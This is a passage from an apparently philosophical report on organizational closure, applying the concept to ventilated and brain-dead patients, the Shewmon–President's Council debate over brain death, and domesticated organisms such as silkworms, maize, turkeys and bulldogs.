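Most other constraints remain. Her kidneys still prompt her marrow to make red blood cells, and those cells carry the oxygen that the kidneys need to renew their own tissue. Her liver makes proteins that keep fluid from leaking out of her blood vessels, and the vessels bring the liver the materials to make those proteins. Her heart pumps blood through the arteries in its own walls. The ventilator does none of this work, so excluding it from the analysis leaves a closed subset that includes most of her body.

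This is a simplified description at the scale of organs. Some of the links might turn out to be indirect under Montévil and Mossio's strict definition, but a body has so many links that the verdict would hold even if several were.

A more serious worry is that all these organs need oxygen, and all of it arrives by ventilator. The body therefore looks a bit like the network in which twenty constraints depended on B alone and nothing closed remained once a device replaced B. But the kidneys also depend on red cells to carry the oxygen and on vessels to bring it close to their tissue, and the patient's own body maintains both.

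A patient who depends on a ventilator will die within minutes if someone switches it off. Her death would show only that she is not self-sufficient, not that she lacks organizational closure. A healthy person in a room without air would die just as quickly, and nobody concludes from this that healthy people lack closure.

The way organs fail is, if anything, evidence for closure. MIT Technology Review describes a sequence that intensive-care staff called the spiral of death. A patient's kidneys stop, inflammation spreads through the blood vessels, blood pressure crashes, and soon the lungs, liver and other organs begin to fail. Damage spreads this way because the organs depend on one another, whereas a worn gear in a watch does not make the case rust. This is not proof of closure, because damage can also spread when dependence runs only one way.

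### Does the ventilator belong to the patient?

The test excludes the ventilator, but the diaphragm did the same job and we counted it as part of the patient. *Minimal Organizational Requirements for the Ascription of Animal Personality to Social Groups* sets out Moreno and Mossio's conditions for when something has a function in an organized system, and these give a reason to treat the two differently. The thing must act as a constraint that helps maintain the organization, constraints of that organization must help maintain the thing, and the organization must have closure. A working diaphragm meets all three conditions. A ventilator meets the first but not the second, because technicians maintain it rather than the patient's organs.

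Lillard complicates this because she found and bought her own replacement iron lung, so her brain and hands helped keep one available. On Montévil and Mossio's definition, this is probably indirect dependence, since someone else built and repaired the machine, and so the iron lung stays outside the closed set. But a patient who oiled and mended her own machine might meet the requirement for direct dependence too. We would then have to choose between a closed set that contains only her body and one that also contains the iron lung, though she would be no less closed on either description.

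*Autopoietic Bodily Integrity* (Wajnerman Paz, Villalobos and Fuentes, 2025) describes functional approaches on which an artifact belongs to a body if it robustly contributes to the body's function. On such a view, the living system is a hybrid of the patient and the ventilator. Nothing in that system maintains the ventilator, so the system is at best partially closed, and calling the patient alone closed ignores part of what keeps her alive.

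This is a reasonable description of how she lives, but it does not change the conclusion. If we add a ventilator that no member of the set maintains, the larger set is not closed, and its only closed part is the patient. "A partly closed hybrid" and "a closed patient who needs a machine" describe the same network with the boundary in different places.

Feedback does not make the hybrid closed either. As *The Triadic Principle of Biology* puts it, "causal feedback is not organizational closure". Many ventilators, for example, assist a breath when the patient tries to inhale, and the air they deliver affects when the patient next tries, but the patient's effort does not repair the ventilator.

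Other arguments for counting devices as body parts concern rights. *The ethics of explantation* proposes that a patient has essentially the same type of right to an implant as to an original body part if the implant does that part's job to a significant degree. *Everyday Cyborgs* quotes a British health notice from 1983 under which an implant becomes the recipient's property. These may be good rules for deciding whether a company can take back a pacemaker, but they would be equally good whoever maintained it, so they don't bear on closure.

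Wajnerman Paz and colleagues prefer a scale on which an object belongs to the body to the degree that it is involved in the body's production of itself. They also set a threshold, and conclude that only a very restricted set of devices can become body parts. *Entrenchment implies that physiological and developmental processes are not organism-bound* takes a middle position, on which such processes can extend beyond the organism but still centre on it. Ventilated breathing fits this position well, because the air moves through a machine but serves a body that the machine did not produce.

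A part from outside can join the closed set if it and the body maintain each other. Transplants are the clearest example of such hybrids. The recipient's blood feeds a donated kidney and the kidney cleans the blood, so the kidney joins the closed set in a way that a dialysis machine does not. The living cells in the part-living devices that MIT Technology Review described in 2003 could also join, if the patient's blood nourished the cells while they treated the blood.

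Some theories make the origin of an organism's parts decisive. *How many ways can you die?* discusses a concept of the organism that requires its parts to come from a fertilized egg and work together as an integrated whole. If medical equipment provides the integration, the patient no longer counts as an organism, because the equipment did not come from the egg. The paper applies this to brain-dead patients, but it also mentions conscious patients who depend on pacemakers or transplanted organs. A concept that excluded these people would be a poor guide to which bodies maintain themselves.

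"Partial" is easier to defend as a description of the evidence. *A Matter of Time* (2026) argues that a claim of closure is weaker when an outside host or experimenter supplies a constraint that was supposed to be internal. It recommends reporting how much each constraint matters, whether the system can regenerate it, how far the system depends on outsiders, and how robust the system is, rather than giving a yes or no. The paralysed patient would have a mixed profile. Her body regenerates blood, skin and liver tissue but not the nerves that drove her breathing. She depends completely on the machine for air, and a power cut could kill her.

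A doctor learns far more from that profile than from the word "closed". The profile weakens the claim that her body maintains everything it needs for breathing, which is false anyway, but not the claim that her kidneys, marrow, liver and heart maintain one another. Barandiaran adds that functions come in degrees, which fits a woman with a quarter of her lung capacity. If the links between organs can be strong or weak, some bodies will be borderline cases of closure, but an alert patient whose other organs are healthy isn't one of them.

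### Taking more away

Borderline cases appear as more organs fail. An intensive-care patient may need a ventilator, dialysis and intravenous feeding at once, along with drugs that nurses adjust to maintain blood pressure. If we exclude this outside support, the breathing muscles and gut are no longer part of the closed set, and neither are the kidneys if they have stopped stimulating the marrow to make red blood cells. The nurses have also taken over some of the body's regulation. The heart, vessels, liver and marrow still do a good deal for one another, so the closed system is still the organism, but the closed set is smaller and fewer links support that conclusion.

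There is no fixed number of machines at which a body stops being closed. Even if ECMO does the work of both the heart and the lungs, the liver still makes proteins that the pump can carry to the blood vessels, and the liver and the vessels still maintain each other. The organism would lose closure if its organs were maintained only by machines and no longer by each other, though each organ might stay alive for a while.

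Transplant teams can keep a donor liver outside the body on a machine that pumps warm, oxygenated fluid through it. The liver is no longer part of a closed organism, but its cells and the cells that line its vessels still send each other signals that help to keep both healthy, so it may have some closure as an organ. This is hard to establish because surgeons usually keep a liver this way for hours or a few days, and much of its tissue takes far longer to renew itself. Over that period, a slowly decaying liver could look the same as one that is maintaining itself.

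Under Montévil and Mossio's rule about parts of larger closed systems, a liver inside a healthy body isn't closed in its own right. If surgeons take it out and its cells go on maintaining one another, it seems to become closed, even though it has gained no new links. This is because its existing links no longer belong to a larger closed system.

The closed system is easier to identify when cells grow in a culture dish. A technician provides nutrients and warmth and removes waste, but each cell builds its own enzymes and membrane. *Exo-autopoietic bodies* contrasts living things with self-producing chemicals that only a test tube keeps together, like the network in the rock pore. A cultured cell holds itself together with a membrane that it makes and repairs, so the dish is only a standing condition. Laboratories still grow cells from Henrietta Lacks, who died of cancer in 1951, so closure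 in cells is not evidence that the organism they came from is closed.

Freezing a cell keeps its parts in place but stops its chemistry. *Exo-autopoietic bodies* treats the frozen cell as a crystal that is not alive but may come back to life if thawed carefully. The frozen parts hardly decay and do nothing to maintain each other, so the freezer preserves the cell's structure and closure plays no part. By contrast, the body of a patient on a ventilator keeps breaking down and rebuilding its own parts.

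## Brain death: when the body's regulation is also lost

The patients in the previous section could not breathe or filter their blood unaided, but most had working brains. Doctors diagnose brain death when every function of the brain has stopped for good, including those of the brainstem, which drives breathing. If a ventilator keeps air moving, the heart can keep beating, and the body stays "warm and pink", in the words of The New Atlantis (2009). The patient has also lost the brain's control of blood pressure, temperature and water balance, so doctors and nurses have to do much of this regulation.

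The debate over whether such patients are dead directly tests how much outside maintenance a body can receive and still be one organism. Both sides accept that many of the organs are alive, since surgeons transplant them, and that the heart would soon stop without the ventilator. According to Moschella (2016), in *Brain Death and Human Organismal Integration*, they disagree about whether the body is a living human organism or a collection of living cells, organs and tissues that coordinate with one another but no longer form a whole.

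This is close to asking whether the body is still organizationally closed. But a cell in a dish can be closed without being a human organism, so deciding whether a body is closed doesn't settle whether someone is dead.

### The brain as the body's integrator

In *History of brain death as death*, De Georgia traces the concept to *A Definition of Irreversible Coma*, a 1968 report by a Harvard committee. The best-known biological rationale came in 1981, when James Bernat, Charles Culver and Bernard Gert defined death as the permanent end of the functioning of the organism as a whole. *How many ways can you die?* recounts that they called a brain-dead patient "merely a group of artificially maintained subsystems". On their view, the brain integrates the other organs, so once its function is lost, a ventilator only hides the organism's death.

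*The intractable problems with brain death and possible solutions* quotes a prediction that accompanied this rationale. The neurologist Julius Korein wrote in 1978 that after brain death the heart would inevitably stop whatever doctors did, most often within 48 hours. If he was right, the brain would resemble constraint B in the network where twenty other constraints depended on B alone, because removing it would leave no organs that could maintain one another for long.

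### Shewmon's long survivors

D. Alan Shewmon, a paediatric neurologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, had once defended brain death and, for a time, a looser standard based on the loss of the cerebral cortex, but he changed his mind about both. In 1998 he published a meta-analysis in the journal *Neurology* that tested the kind of prediction Korein had made.

Shewmon searched more than 12,200 sources for patients whose hearts had kept beating for at least a week after a formal diagnosis of brain death. About 175 cases qualified, and 56 had enough detail for statistical analysis. He accepted a diagnosis if the source described standard tests or if doctors had formally declared brain death. When treatment was withdrawn, he counted the patient as surviving until that day and assumed nothing about what would have happened next.

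The chance of survival fell by half every two to three months at first, then much more slowly after a year. Younger patients and those whose illness or injury had mainly affected the brain survived longer. Blood pressure was often unstable early on but tended to settle. Some patients left hospital on ventilators for nursing facilities or their families' homes.

One patient, who had caught bacterial meningitis as a small child, had survived for more than fourteen years after being diagnosed as brain-dead when Shewmon published. His heart stopped in January 2004, more than twenty years after the diagnosis. Pathologists who examined his brain found a calcified shell with no recognizable brain tissue inside.

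*Controversies in the Determination of Death* (US President's Council on Bioethics, 2008) reports two main complaints from critics, that many of the patients might not have been properly diagnosed and that long survival was rare compared with a rapid loss of heartbeat. Eelco Wijdicks and Bernat called the cases "anecdotes yearning for a denominator".

It is hard to know how often a brain-dead patient's heart could keep beating on long-term support, because doctors usually remove organs for transplant or switch off the ventilator once they diagnose brain death. The neurologist Ronald Cranford thought that a systematic study of long-term support would be morally indefensible and extremely expensive. Critics still complain that the diagnosis is self-fulfilling, and *Taking the pulse of brain death* (Gambardella, Nappi and colleagues, 2024) cites this complaint as a reason for its meta-analysis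 of what happens when support continues.

Doctors have also supported the bodies of brain-dead pregnant women for a different reason, to benefit the fetus. A 2003 survey found eleven such cases, with support lasting between 36 hours and 107 days. It found no reports of failed attempts, although doctors may be less likely to publish failures.

The criticisms limit what Shewmon's numbers can show. Because he required a week's survival, his curve leaves out everyone whose heart stopped sooner, and it can't be used to estimate how long the average brain-dead body would last. But one sound counterexample is enough to refute the claim that collapse is inevitable, and a misdiagnosis is hard to believe in the case of the boy with meningitis. So the other links in the body don't always fail soon after the brain does.

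### What the body still does

In 2001 Shewmon listed functions that at least some brain-dead bodies perform without the brain's help. Wounds heal through interactions among blood cells, vessel linings, soft tissue and bone marrow. The immune system fights infections, sometimes with a fever. The liver, muscles, fat and hormone-producing glands balance the body's energy. The bodies also stay warmer than their surroundings, though cooler than normal and with the help of blankets.

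One item closely resembles a control loop. The heart releases a hormone that affects how much renin the kidneys secrete, and renin influences blood pressure by acting on the muscle in the vessel walls. The heart then must pump against that pressure. This regulation doesn't pass through the brain.

Other items are better evidence of maintenance. Children grow in proportion after the diagnosis, which takes years of new bone, vessels and skin.

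The list also includes a child who went through puberty, but that case may not belong there. Puberty normally depends on signals from the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, so the case may be evidence that part of the child's brain was still working. The Council acknowledges that some patients who meet the tests for brain death still secrete a hormone from the hypothalamus that controls how much water the kidneys retain.

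*Death, unity, and the brain* reports that, for Shewmon, a body has integrity when its cells and tissues all interact in a way that resists decay. This is very close to closure, but interaction is a looser relation than maintenance, and his list mixes the two. Showing that parts rebuild one another takes something like wound healing, because a stress response to a surgical incision shows only that they react to one another.

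### The comparison with a severed spinal cord

A patient whose spinal cord has been cut high in the neck can be fully conscious although the brain has lost most of its connections to the body below. Shewmon (1999), in *Spinal shock and \`brain death'*, compared the two conditions, and he later put the argument in a form that runs roughly as follows:

1. A ventilated patient whose brain is disconnected from the body is a severely disabled organism, not a conscious head attached to a bag of organs.
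2. For the rest of the body, a brain that doesn't work has the same effects as a brain that is disconnected.
3. So a patient whose brain doesn't work is also a severely disabled organism, though an unconscious one.

The second premise is too strong. A brain cut off from the spinal cord can regulate the body in ways that a dead brain can't, because the vagus nerve runs from the brainstem to the heart and gut without passing through the cord, and the pituitary gland still releases hormones into the blood. Yet this difference may not support the older rationale. People who have lost the pituitary gland live for decades on replacement hormones, and nobody thinks that blocking the vagus nerve with a drug would turn a patient into a collection of organs.

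Shewmon also proposed a test: if a body needs less technological assistance than a similar body that is clearly alive, it must be at least as well integrated. Soon after the injury, patients with a cut spinal cord often need drugs to support a slow heartbeat, while some brain-dead patients who have stabilized do not. The test is a fair answer to the claim that a brain-dead body is a mere collection of parts because it needs machines. It works less well as a measure of closure, which doesn't depend on how much help a body needs.

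His other test asks whether the whole has a property that arises from the interaction of its parts and that no part has alone. He recognized that passing this test was not enough to make something an organism, because societies can pass it too, as *Death as the Cessation of an Organism and the Moral Status Alternative* reports.

### The Council's reply: vital work

The President's Council gave up the older rationale because of Shewmon's evidence. It set out one position that treats these patients as possibly alive, and another that defends brain death without assuming that the brain integrates the body. Under the second position, an organism is a whole as long as it can do its own "fundamental vital work", which means preserving itself by getting what it needs from its surroundings.

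Such work takes openness to the surroundings, an ability to act on them, and a felt need that drives the action. Breathing involves all three. When carbon dioxide builds up in the blood, the brainstem detects it and makes the diaphragm contract. The need doesn't have to be conscious, so an unconscious patient who breathes unaided is plainly alive on this view. The Council accuses Shewmon of overlooking the drive to breathe by reducing breathing to the movement of air plus some chemistry.

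The Council is partly right. In this report's terms, it recognizes that natural breathing includes regulation as well as the movement of air. A ventilator set to a fixed rate delivers the same air whether the patient is cool or feverish, whereas a healthy brainstem increases breathing when the body needs more air.

But conscious patients with a high spinal injury also lack the ability to breathe, and the Council does not want to call them dead. It therefore treats signs of consciousness as equally good evidence that an organism is alive, so that only someone who has permanently lost both is dead. On this view the conscious patient is alive, but only because she is conscious, since her own efforts don't bring in any air.

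A harder case is a patient with the same spinal injury who is also permanently unconscious. Her brainstem may still detect carbon dioxide and send signals to breathe, but they never reach her diaphragm. Under a literal reading of the Council's rule, she is dead, because both signs are missing and nothing can restore them. If the signals alone count as a drive to breathe, she is alive, but then the rule has changed, because it no longer requires her to move air. The Council would probably refuse to declare her dead, because it requires a diagnosis of total brain failure and doubts that doctors can otherwise know that consciousness is permanently lost. That policy is sensible, but it doesn't explain why her body is an organism.

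*How many ways can you die?* raises the more basic objection that the definition is circular, because we can't tell whether an organism as a whole is preserving itself until we know what counts as the organism as a whole. In *The End of a Human Organism as a Self-Moving Whole*, the philosopher Adam Omelianchuk has tried to repair the definition by treating the vital work as a capacity to develop the capacity to move towards the ends typical of the species.

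The Council's conditions look more like an account of agency than of closure. Barandiaran and colleagues similarly require an agent to be an active source of its interactions and to regulate them by its own norms. A brain-dead body does nothing to obtain air or food, so it may well fail those requirements. It could still be closed, like the kitten that maintains its own tissues while its mother keeps it warm.

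### Condic, Moschella and Nair-Collins

Condic (2016), in *Determination of Death*, accepts that the cells of a brain-dead body communicate, but she distinguishes coordination from integration. Cells that exchange signals can coordinate a response to a specific event, such as an infection. She argues that this is not the integrated function of a living human being, which after birth requires a working brain. Her argument is strongest against the items on Shewmon's list that look like local reactions. Blood can clot in a test tube, for example, so clotting does not show that an organism is present.

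The claim that a brain-dead body shows only coordination, not integration, is less convincing for growth, or for exchanges in which the liver, marrow and vessels keep one another supplied for years. If these count only as coordination, then integration must require more than mutual maintenance, presumably control that takes account of the whole body at once. We would then need a reason to think that only this kind of control makes an organism. Condic limits the claim to life after birth, which makes that reason harder to find, since an embryo develops for weeks before it has a working brain.

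Moschella holds that a human organism must have a root capacity to integrate itself, and that having the physical basis for either sentience or control of breathing and circulation shows this capacity. She attributes the homeostasis of a brain-dead body (its stable internal conditions) to artificial support, so she does not count it as evidence of the capacity. In other work she argues that every organism has a master part that directly or indirectly controls all the others, and that in adult humans this is the central nervous system.

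She is right to worry about artificial support. If doctors produced the stability by adjusting each organ separately, it would not be evidence of what the organs do for one another. But a body that needs support may still do some of the work itself. *How many ways can you die?* points out that the kidneys, liver, bones and glands jointly maintain homeostasis, and that a patient with a healthy brain and failed kidneys would also die without dialysis or a transplant. Closure does not require a master part, since in a ring of three constraints each one matters and none controls the rest.

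Michael Nair-Collins defends the opposite view. He describes organisms as systems that resist decay, in which interdependent structures together keep the fluid around the cells in a suitable state. On his account, death is the irreversible loss of the capacity to do this, and many brain-dead patients still have that capacity. His account is the closest to organizational closure, and it treats the brain as one contributor among many.

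The main objection to his account is that it doesn't define where an organism stops. A kidney also resists decay, so perhaps the brain-dead body is only a large living part of a former organism. Montévil and Mossio's rule against ascribing closure to parts of a larger closed system can help answer this. Once the brain is dead, the rest of the body is not part of any such system. If its organs maintain one another, the body itself is the closed system, however many functions it has lost.

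### One body, several verdicts

Perhaps the two sides disagree because they use different concepts of an organism. *How many ways can you die?* applies several concepts from biology to the brain-dead body and gets different answers.

| Concept | What makes something an organism | Verdict on the brain-dead body |
|---|---|---|
| Developmental | Its cells all come from one fertilized egg | An organism, even once it starts to decay |
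| Functional developmental | Its parts come from one fertilized egg and work as an integrated whole | Not an organism, if medical equipment provides the integration |
| Immunological | Its immune system tolerates the parts | An organism, because it still fights infections |
| Evolutionary | It can reproduce | A reproducer only with outside machinery, like a virus |

Nowak (2024), in *Organismal Superposition Problem and Nihilist Challenge in the Definition of Death*, says there are about 26 such concepts. He compares the patient to Schrödinger's cat, alive and dead at the same time, which makes the situation sound stranger than it is. A body can satisfy one definition and fail another without contradiction, just as a tomato is a fruit to a botanist and a vegetable to a cook.

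The concepts also aren't equally suited to working out who has died. The developmental concept is unsuitable because it implies that a person whose body has turned to dust can still be alive if an identical twin survives. Biologists may have good uses for it in other contexts.

Under Nowak's preferred definition, a system must regenerate itself, have a closed membrane and be able to maintain homeostasis. Brain-dead patients qualify because their wounds heal and they fight infections. They need a ventilator and nursing care, but he regards this as a difference of degree because everyone needs a friendly environment. People with pacemakers, for instance, have to avoid strong magnetic fields.

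The idea of a friendly environment is too broad here. A room without magnets is a standing condition, whereas a nurse who raises a drug dose because the patient's blood pressure has dropped is regulating the patient. These two kinds of help differ in more than amount, though whether the difference matters depends on the concept.

### The law and the hypothalamus

Every American state has treated brain death as death since the early 1980s. The model statute, the Uniform Determination of Death Act of 1981, requires the irreversible loss of all functions of the entire brain. Bedside tests can only approximate that requirement, and they don't check whether the hypothalamus still regulates water balance. British practice avoids this mismatch by requiring only the loss of brainstem function. The neurologist Christopher Pallis defended the British standard on the grounds that both consciousness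 and breathing need the brainstem.

The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, began to revise the act but paused in 2023 without an agreed text, so the 1981 wording remains the basis of American law. That same year, medical societies issued a new guideline that allows doctors to declare brain death despite evidence that the brain still regulates hormones. *Complexity of defining death* similarly argues that an organism can be dead even if its hypothalamus retains some control of salt and water.

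In *The Fundamental Concept of Death*, Shewmon objects that neurologists can't leave the concept of death to philosophers, because the choice of tests depends on what one thinks death is. He has a point. If brain death means that the body has lost its integration, it is odd to ignore a part of the brain that still helps to integrate it. If it means the loss of consciousness and breathing, a working hypothalamus matters much less, but then the original biological rationale no longer applies.

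The uncertainty also affects transplants, because surgeons follow the "dead donor rule", which forbids them to cause a donor's death by removing vital organs. Brugger (2016), in *Are Brain Dead Individuals Dead?*, argues that there is reasonable doubt whether these bodies have lost the capacity to organize themselves. Such doubt might justify caution about taking organs even if the patients are in fact dead.

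### Does closure require regulation?

"Integration" can mean that the parts of a body maintain one another, or that something adjusts them to one another as conditions change. Shewmon's best evidence concerns maintenance, while the Council, Condic and Moschella put more weight on adjustment. So they can agree about what a body is doing and still disagree about whether it is integrated.

Montévil and Mossio define closure only in terms of mutual maintenance and don't mention any response to change. If Bich is right that the two catalysts in his rock pore already have a basic form of closure, closure can exist without regulation.

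Regulation still affects how long closure lasts. Two catalysts that always work at the same rate may run down when the temperature falls, while a network that responds to the cold can carry on. Someone might therefore want to reserve "organism" for closed systems that also regulate themselves, and Bich's later emphasis on regulation points in that direction. But regulation would then be an additional requirement for being an organism, and adding it to the definition of closure would hide the difference between a body that has lost its controls and one whose parts no longer maintain each other.

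Even with the additional requirement, the result for brain death depends on how much regulation a body must have. A body whose kidneys respond to a hormone from the heart still regulates itself to some extent. It would pass a rule that required only some regulation, but fail one that required central control of breathing and blood pressure. A patient might fail an intermediate rule in the first days of intensive care but pass it after stabilizing and going home.

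Setting outside help aside also works differently for devices and staff. A ventilator at a fixed rate replaces an identifiable function, so we can remove it from the diagram and see which links are left. Staff who continually adjust the whole body can affect many links at once, as when they change the drip after reading the sodium level and then change a drug after noticing the blood pressure. If we set the staff aside, we lose their adjustments, but not necessarily every process they adjusted. An operator who keeps correcting a group of AI agents is more like these staff than like the ventilator.

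Suppose a nurse gives a drug that keeps the patient's blood vessels tight enough for blood to reach the liver. The liver then makes proteins that help keep fluid inside the vessels. The nurse lets the liver and the vessels maintain each other but does not do it for them, and both links remain when we leave the nurse out of the set.

Now suppose a team puts each organ on its own pump, supplies each with separately mixed fluid, and adjusts the pumps so that the readings match those of a healthy person. The readings might be better than those of the patient with the drip. But the liver's proteins would no longer reach the vessels that used to feed it, and the marrow's new cells would no longer carry oxygen to the liver. The organs would be alive and very well regulated, but they would no longer form a closed system.

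## Domestication: care, reproduction and breeding supplied from outside

The liver, marrow and blood vessels of a healthy farm animal maintain one another without the farmer's help, unlike organs on separate pumps. But many domesticated plants and animals would not survive long without people, and some can't reproduce without them. People caused much of this dependence through breeding.

### Care, reproduction and selection

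People provide domesticated plants and animals with three things. Daily care includes food, shelter, warmth and protection from predators. Help with reproduction includes planting, artificial insemination and assisted birth. Selection means choosing which individuals reproduce, so that some traits become more common over the generations.

In Eat This Podcast's *A Fresh Look at Domestication* (2025), the archaeologist Robert Spengler distinguishes cultivation from domestication. Cultivation is a cultural process, the set of things people do to maintain a population of plants or animals. Domestication is an evolutionary process that often, but not always, results from cultivation. Asian elephants are an exception. People have kept and trained them for thousands of years but have mostly caught them in the wild instead of breeding them, so the elephants have had a lot of care and very little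 selection.

Care acts on an animal that is already alive. Hay is a supply and a barn is a standing condition, and neither removes any of the links between the animal's organs. A farmer who turns up a heat lamp for shivering chicks, however, also takes over some of their regulation. Help with reproduction mostly affects the offspring, and it rarely takes over any of the work the mother's organs do to maintain one another.

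Selection does not keep a living individual going, but it can remove a link from every member of a breed before any of them is born. Some strains of laboratory mice, for example, inherit a defect that leaves them without a working immune system. Laboratories partly make up for this by keeping the mice in cages with filtered air.

### What fails without people

People in China domesticated the silkworm, the caterpillar of the moth *Bombyx mori*, about 5,000 years ago. A newly hatched caterpillar multiplies its weight by roughly 10,000 in about four weeks if someone keeps bringing it mulberry leaves. It rarely crawls far to find food and doesn't grip branches well, so most caterpillars would starve or be eaten outdoors. The adult has wings but can't fly, so males and females have to emerge near each other to mate. Although people supply the food, the caterpillar itself digests the leaves, builds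 the tissue and replaces its skin four times.

Maize fails at a later stage, seed dispersal. The plant grows, the wind pollinates it, and its ears fill with viable seeds. Its wild ancestor, a Mexican grass called teosinte, has small ears that break apart and scatter a dozen or so hard-cased kernels. An ear of maize holds several hundred kernels on a cob that stays in one piece inside its husk. If the ear falls to the ground, the seedlings come up in a clump and compete for light and water. Stray plants often appear in a field the following year, but maize populations seldom last unless people separate the kernels and sow them.

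The Cavendish banana, which accounts for nearly half of the world's banana crop, has three sets of chromosomes instead of two. This disrupts the formation of pollen and egg cells, so the plant almost never makes seeds. Its fruit develops without fertilization. The plant reproduces by sending up shoots from its underground stem, which growers dig up and plant elsewhere. An untended clump can keep sending up shoots for years, but it can't spread far or produce the new combinations of genes that might resist a new disease.

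Broad-breasted turkeys have trouble mating because breeders have selected them for breast meat for decades. The average American turkey weighs about 14 kilograms at slaughter, roughly twice the 1960 figure, according to the US Department of Agriculture. Breeding males are heavier still, and too broad to mount a hen safely. The birds still produce semen and eggs, but farm workers have to collect the semen and inseminate the hens. Nearly all commercial turkeys are conceived this way.

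Some dog breeds have difficulty giving birth. Katy Evans and Vicki Adams surveyed British owners of pedigree dogs and reported in 2010 that vets had delivered more than 80 per cent of Boston terrier, bulldog and French bulldog litters by caesarean section. The puppies have large heads and the mothers have narrow pelvises. The share of births that would fail without surgery is probably lower, because some owners book the operation as a precaution. But an obstructed birth can kill the mother as well as her puppies, so in these cases help with reproduction also keeps the mother alive.

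### A body and its lineage

A lineage, or line of ancestors and descendants, can end even though each of its members maintains itself. Mules are almost always sterile, so there are still mules only because people keep crossing horses with donkeys. But a mule's heart, liver and marrow maintain one another just as a horse's do, and mules have a reputation for living longer than horses.

Neutering is slightly more complicated, because testes and ovaries also release hormones that help maintain bone and muscle. A neutered dog has therefore lost a member of its closed set, as a patient does when a kidney fails, but its other organs still maintain one another.

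If every turkey farm stopped inseminating hens, each living turkey would remain as organizationally closed as before, but the breed would die out when the last of them died. This would show that the lineage depends on people, but not that any of the birds had lacked closure.

### Semen and the next generation

Theories of biological function make it harder to separate the individual from the lineage. In *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) argue that a part's function depends on how the system is organized now. The part must help maintain the system, and the system must help maintain the part. A working diaphragm meets these conditions, unlike a ventilator.

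Semen clearly has a function, but it appears to fail these conditions because no single individual meets both. The male's body produces semen but isn't maintained by it, and the offspring that semen helps to bring about didn't produce it.

In *Biological organization and cross-generation functions*, Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011) consider several solutions before offering their own. Gerhard Schlosser and Peter McLaughlin argued that a trait has a function if its effects help to reproduce that trait, whether in the same body or a new one. This definition gives semen a function, but it may also give one to a tumour, which reproduces itself while harming the body. Craig Delancey preferred two definitions, one for traits that sustain an individual and another for traits that produce new individuals.

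Wayne Christensen and Mark Bickhard proposed that semen contributes to a larger autonomous system, such as the lineage or species. Delancey objected that a species has no clear boundaries or stable form. Saborido and colleagues think an ecosystem is a more plausible candidate, but they don't believe we need any such system to explain what semen is for.

Their solution begins with a single animal, whose materials and shape change throughout its life. We treat its successive stages as one organization because each stage passes its organization on to the next through a continuous material connection. If we treated the animal at each moment as a separate system, its heart would be produced by one system and help to maintain the next, so no system would maintain itself.

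Saborido and colleagues argue that a parent and its offspring together meet the same standard. They cite James Griesemer's point that reproduction involves a material overlap, in which parts of the parent become parts of the offspring. The two then form an organization that outlasts either of them. Semen comes from this organization and helps to maintain it, so it meets the conditions after all. For them, whether we consider one animal or the pair is only a question of "zooming".

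They also think reproduction is a common form of self-maintenance in simple chemical systems. A system that replaces its components faster than they decay will grow and eventually divide, while one that replaces them more slowly will fall apart. A system stays the same size only if the two rates match, which is unlikely.

The comparison with a single animal has a weakness because lineages branch. The stages of one turkey's life occur in sequence, but a hen can have a hundred offspring alive at once. Each is materially continuous with her and so belongs to the same organization, even though the grown offspring do nothing to maintain her or each other. The organs of a hen and her adult daughter, like those of two strangers, have overall closure but not strict closure.

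Saborido and colleagues anticipate the objection that parents and offspring can be alive at the same time. They reply that this overlap doesn't matter if the offspring inherited its self-maintaining organization from the parent. Inheritance is a reasonable basis for explaining what semen is for, but it doesn't show that members of a lineage maintain one another as a hen's organs do. It is therefore safer to ask about each hen's closure separately.

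### When people carry out a step

This account implies that turkey semen keeps its function when a farm worker carries it to the hen, because the male's body made it and material from the sperm becomes part of the embryo. The worker replaces the male's mating behaviour, much as a ventilator replaces the diaphragm. A caesarean replaces even less, since the puppies have already developed inside their mother. With bananas, there is no gap between parent and offspring, because the shoot is part of the parent plant until somebody digs it up.

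Plant breeders sometimes intervene much earlier. Macquarie University's *White grapes and seedless grapes* describes how they cross two seedless varieties, remove the tiny embryos from the young fruit before the embryos abort, and grow them in tissue culture. The culture nourishes the embryo as a developing seed otherwise would. But the embryo came from its parents, so the material connection remains.

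The connection would break if a laboratory built an organism from a stored genetic sequence without using any material from a parent. Griesemer distinguishes reproduction from "mere transmission or copying of form". On the account of Saborido and colleagues, the new organism would not continue the organization of the organism whose sequence was copied, though it could still maintain its own body.

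Reproducing with another species' help is also common in the wild. Many plants rely on insects to move their pollen and on birds to spread their seeds. A pollinating bee does roughly the same job as the worker on the turkey farm. Unlike the worker, the bee presumably doesn't intend the result, but intention isn't part of the definition of closure.

People also provide conditions that stay the same from one generation to the next. Silkworm farmers have fed caterpillars on trays for so long that the trays are as regular a part of a silkworm's life as its genes. *Conserving Functions across Generations* defines heredity as the conservation across generations of constraints that belong to a closed system, and counts everything else that stays stable as part of the environment. The caterpillars don't make or repair the trays, so the trays, unlike the genes, belong to the environment. People also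 depend on their crops and livestock, but whether that makes the farmer part of the system is a separate question.

### When care ends

Feral populations descend from domesticated organisms but live outside human control. Gering, Incorvaia and colleagues (2019), in *Getting Back to Nature*, report that such escapes are frequent. The US Department of Agriculture estimates that the country has more than six million feral pigs. Dogs have also gone feral. *Going Wild in the City* dates their arrival in Oceania, which had no native canids, to some 3,300 years ago, and dingoes still live wild in Australia.

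The survival of feral pigs doesn't show that the first pigs to escape could already do without people. Many feral pigs have wild boar among their ancestors, and the pigs that coped badly left few descendants. We also see only the populations that survived, and many other escapes may have failed without leaving a trace.

The survivors changed as well. According to *Impact of feralization on evolutionary trajectories*, a study of cats on islands, going feral often greatly strengthens natural and sexual selection but rarely restores the ancestral form fully. Traits that look like a return to the wild may have a different genetic basis from those of the wild ancestor. *The New Is Old* describes how new conditions can expose the effects of previously silent genes in weedy rice, a feral relative of the crop. Selection continues without people, so a feral lineage may come to need less help than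 its founders did.

The table compares what would probably happen to an individual organism and to its lineage if people stopped helping. Several entries are estimates based on how each organism feeds and breeds, because people rarely abandon organisms such as turkeys to observe the result.

| | The individual | The lineage |
|---|---|---|
| Silkworm | Starves within days if it has no leaves | Probably ends within a few generations |
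| Maize | Can finish the season and ripen its seed | Usually ends within a few years |
| Cavendish banana | Keeps producing shoots, perhaps for years | May last locally but hardly spreads |
| Broad-breasted turkey | May live for a while if it finds food and avoids predators | Ends with the birds already alive, apart from rare matings |
| Bulldog | May survive for a time as a stray | Survives mainly through crosses with other dogs |
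| Pig | Often finds its own food | Often persists and spreads |

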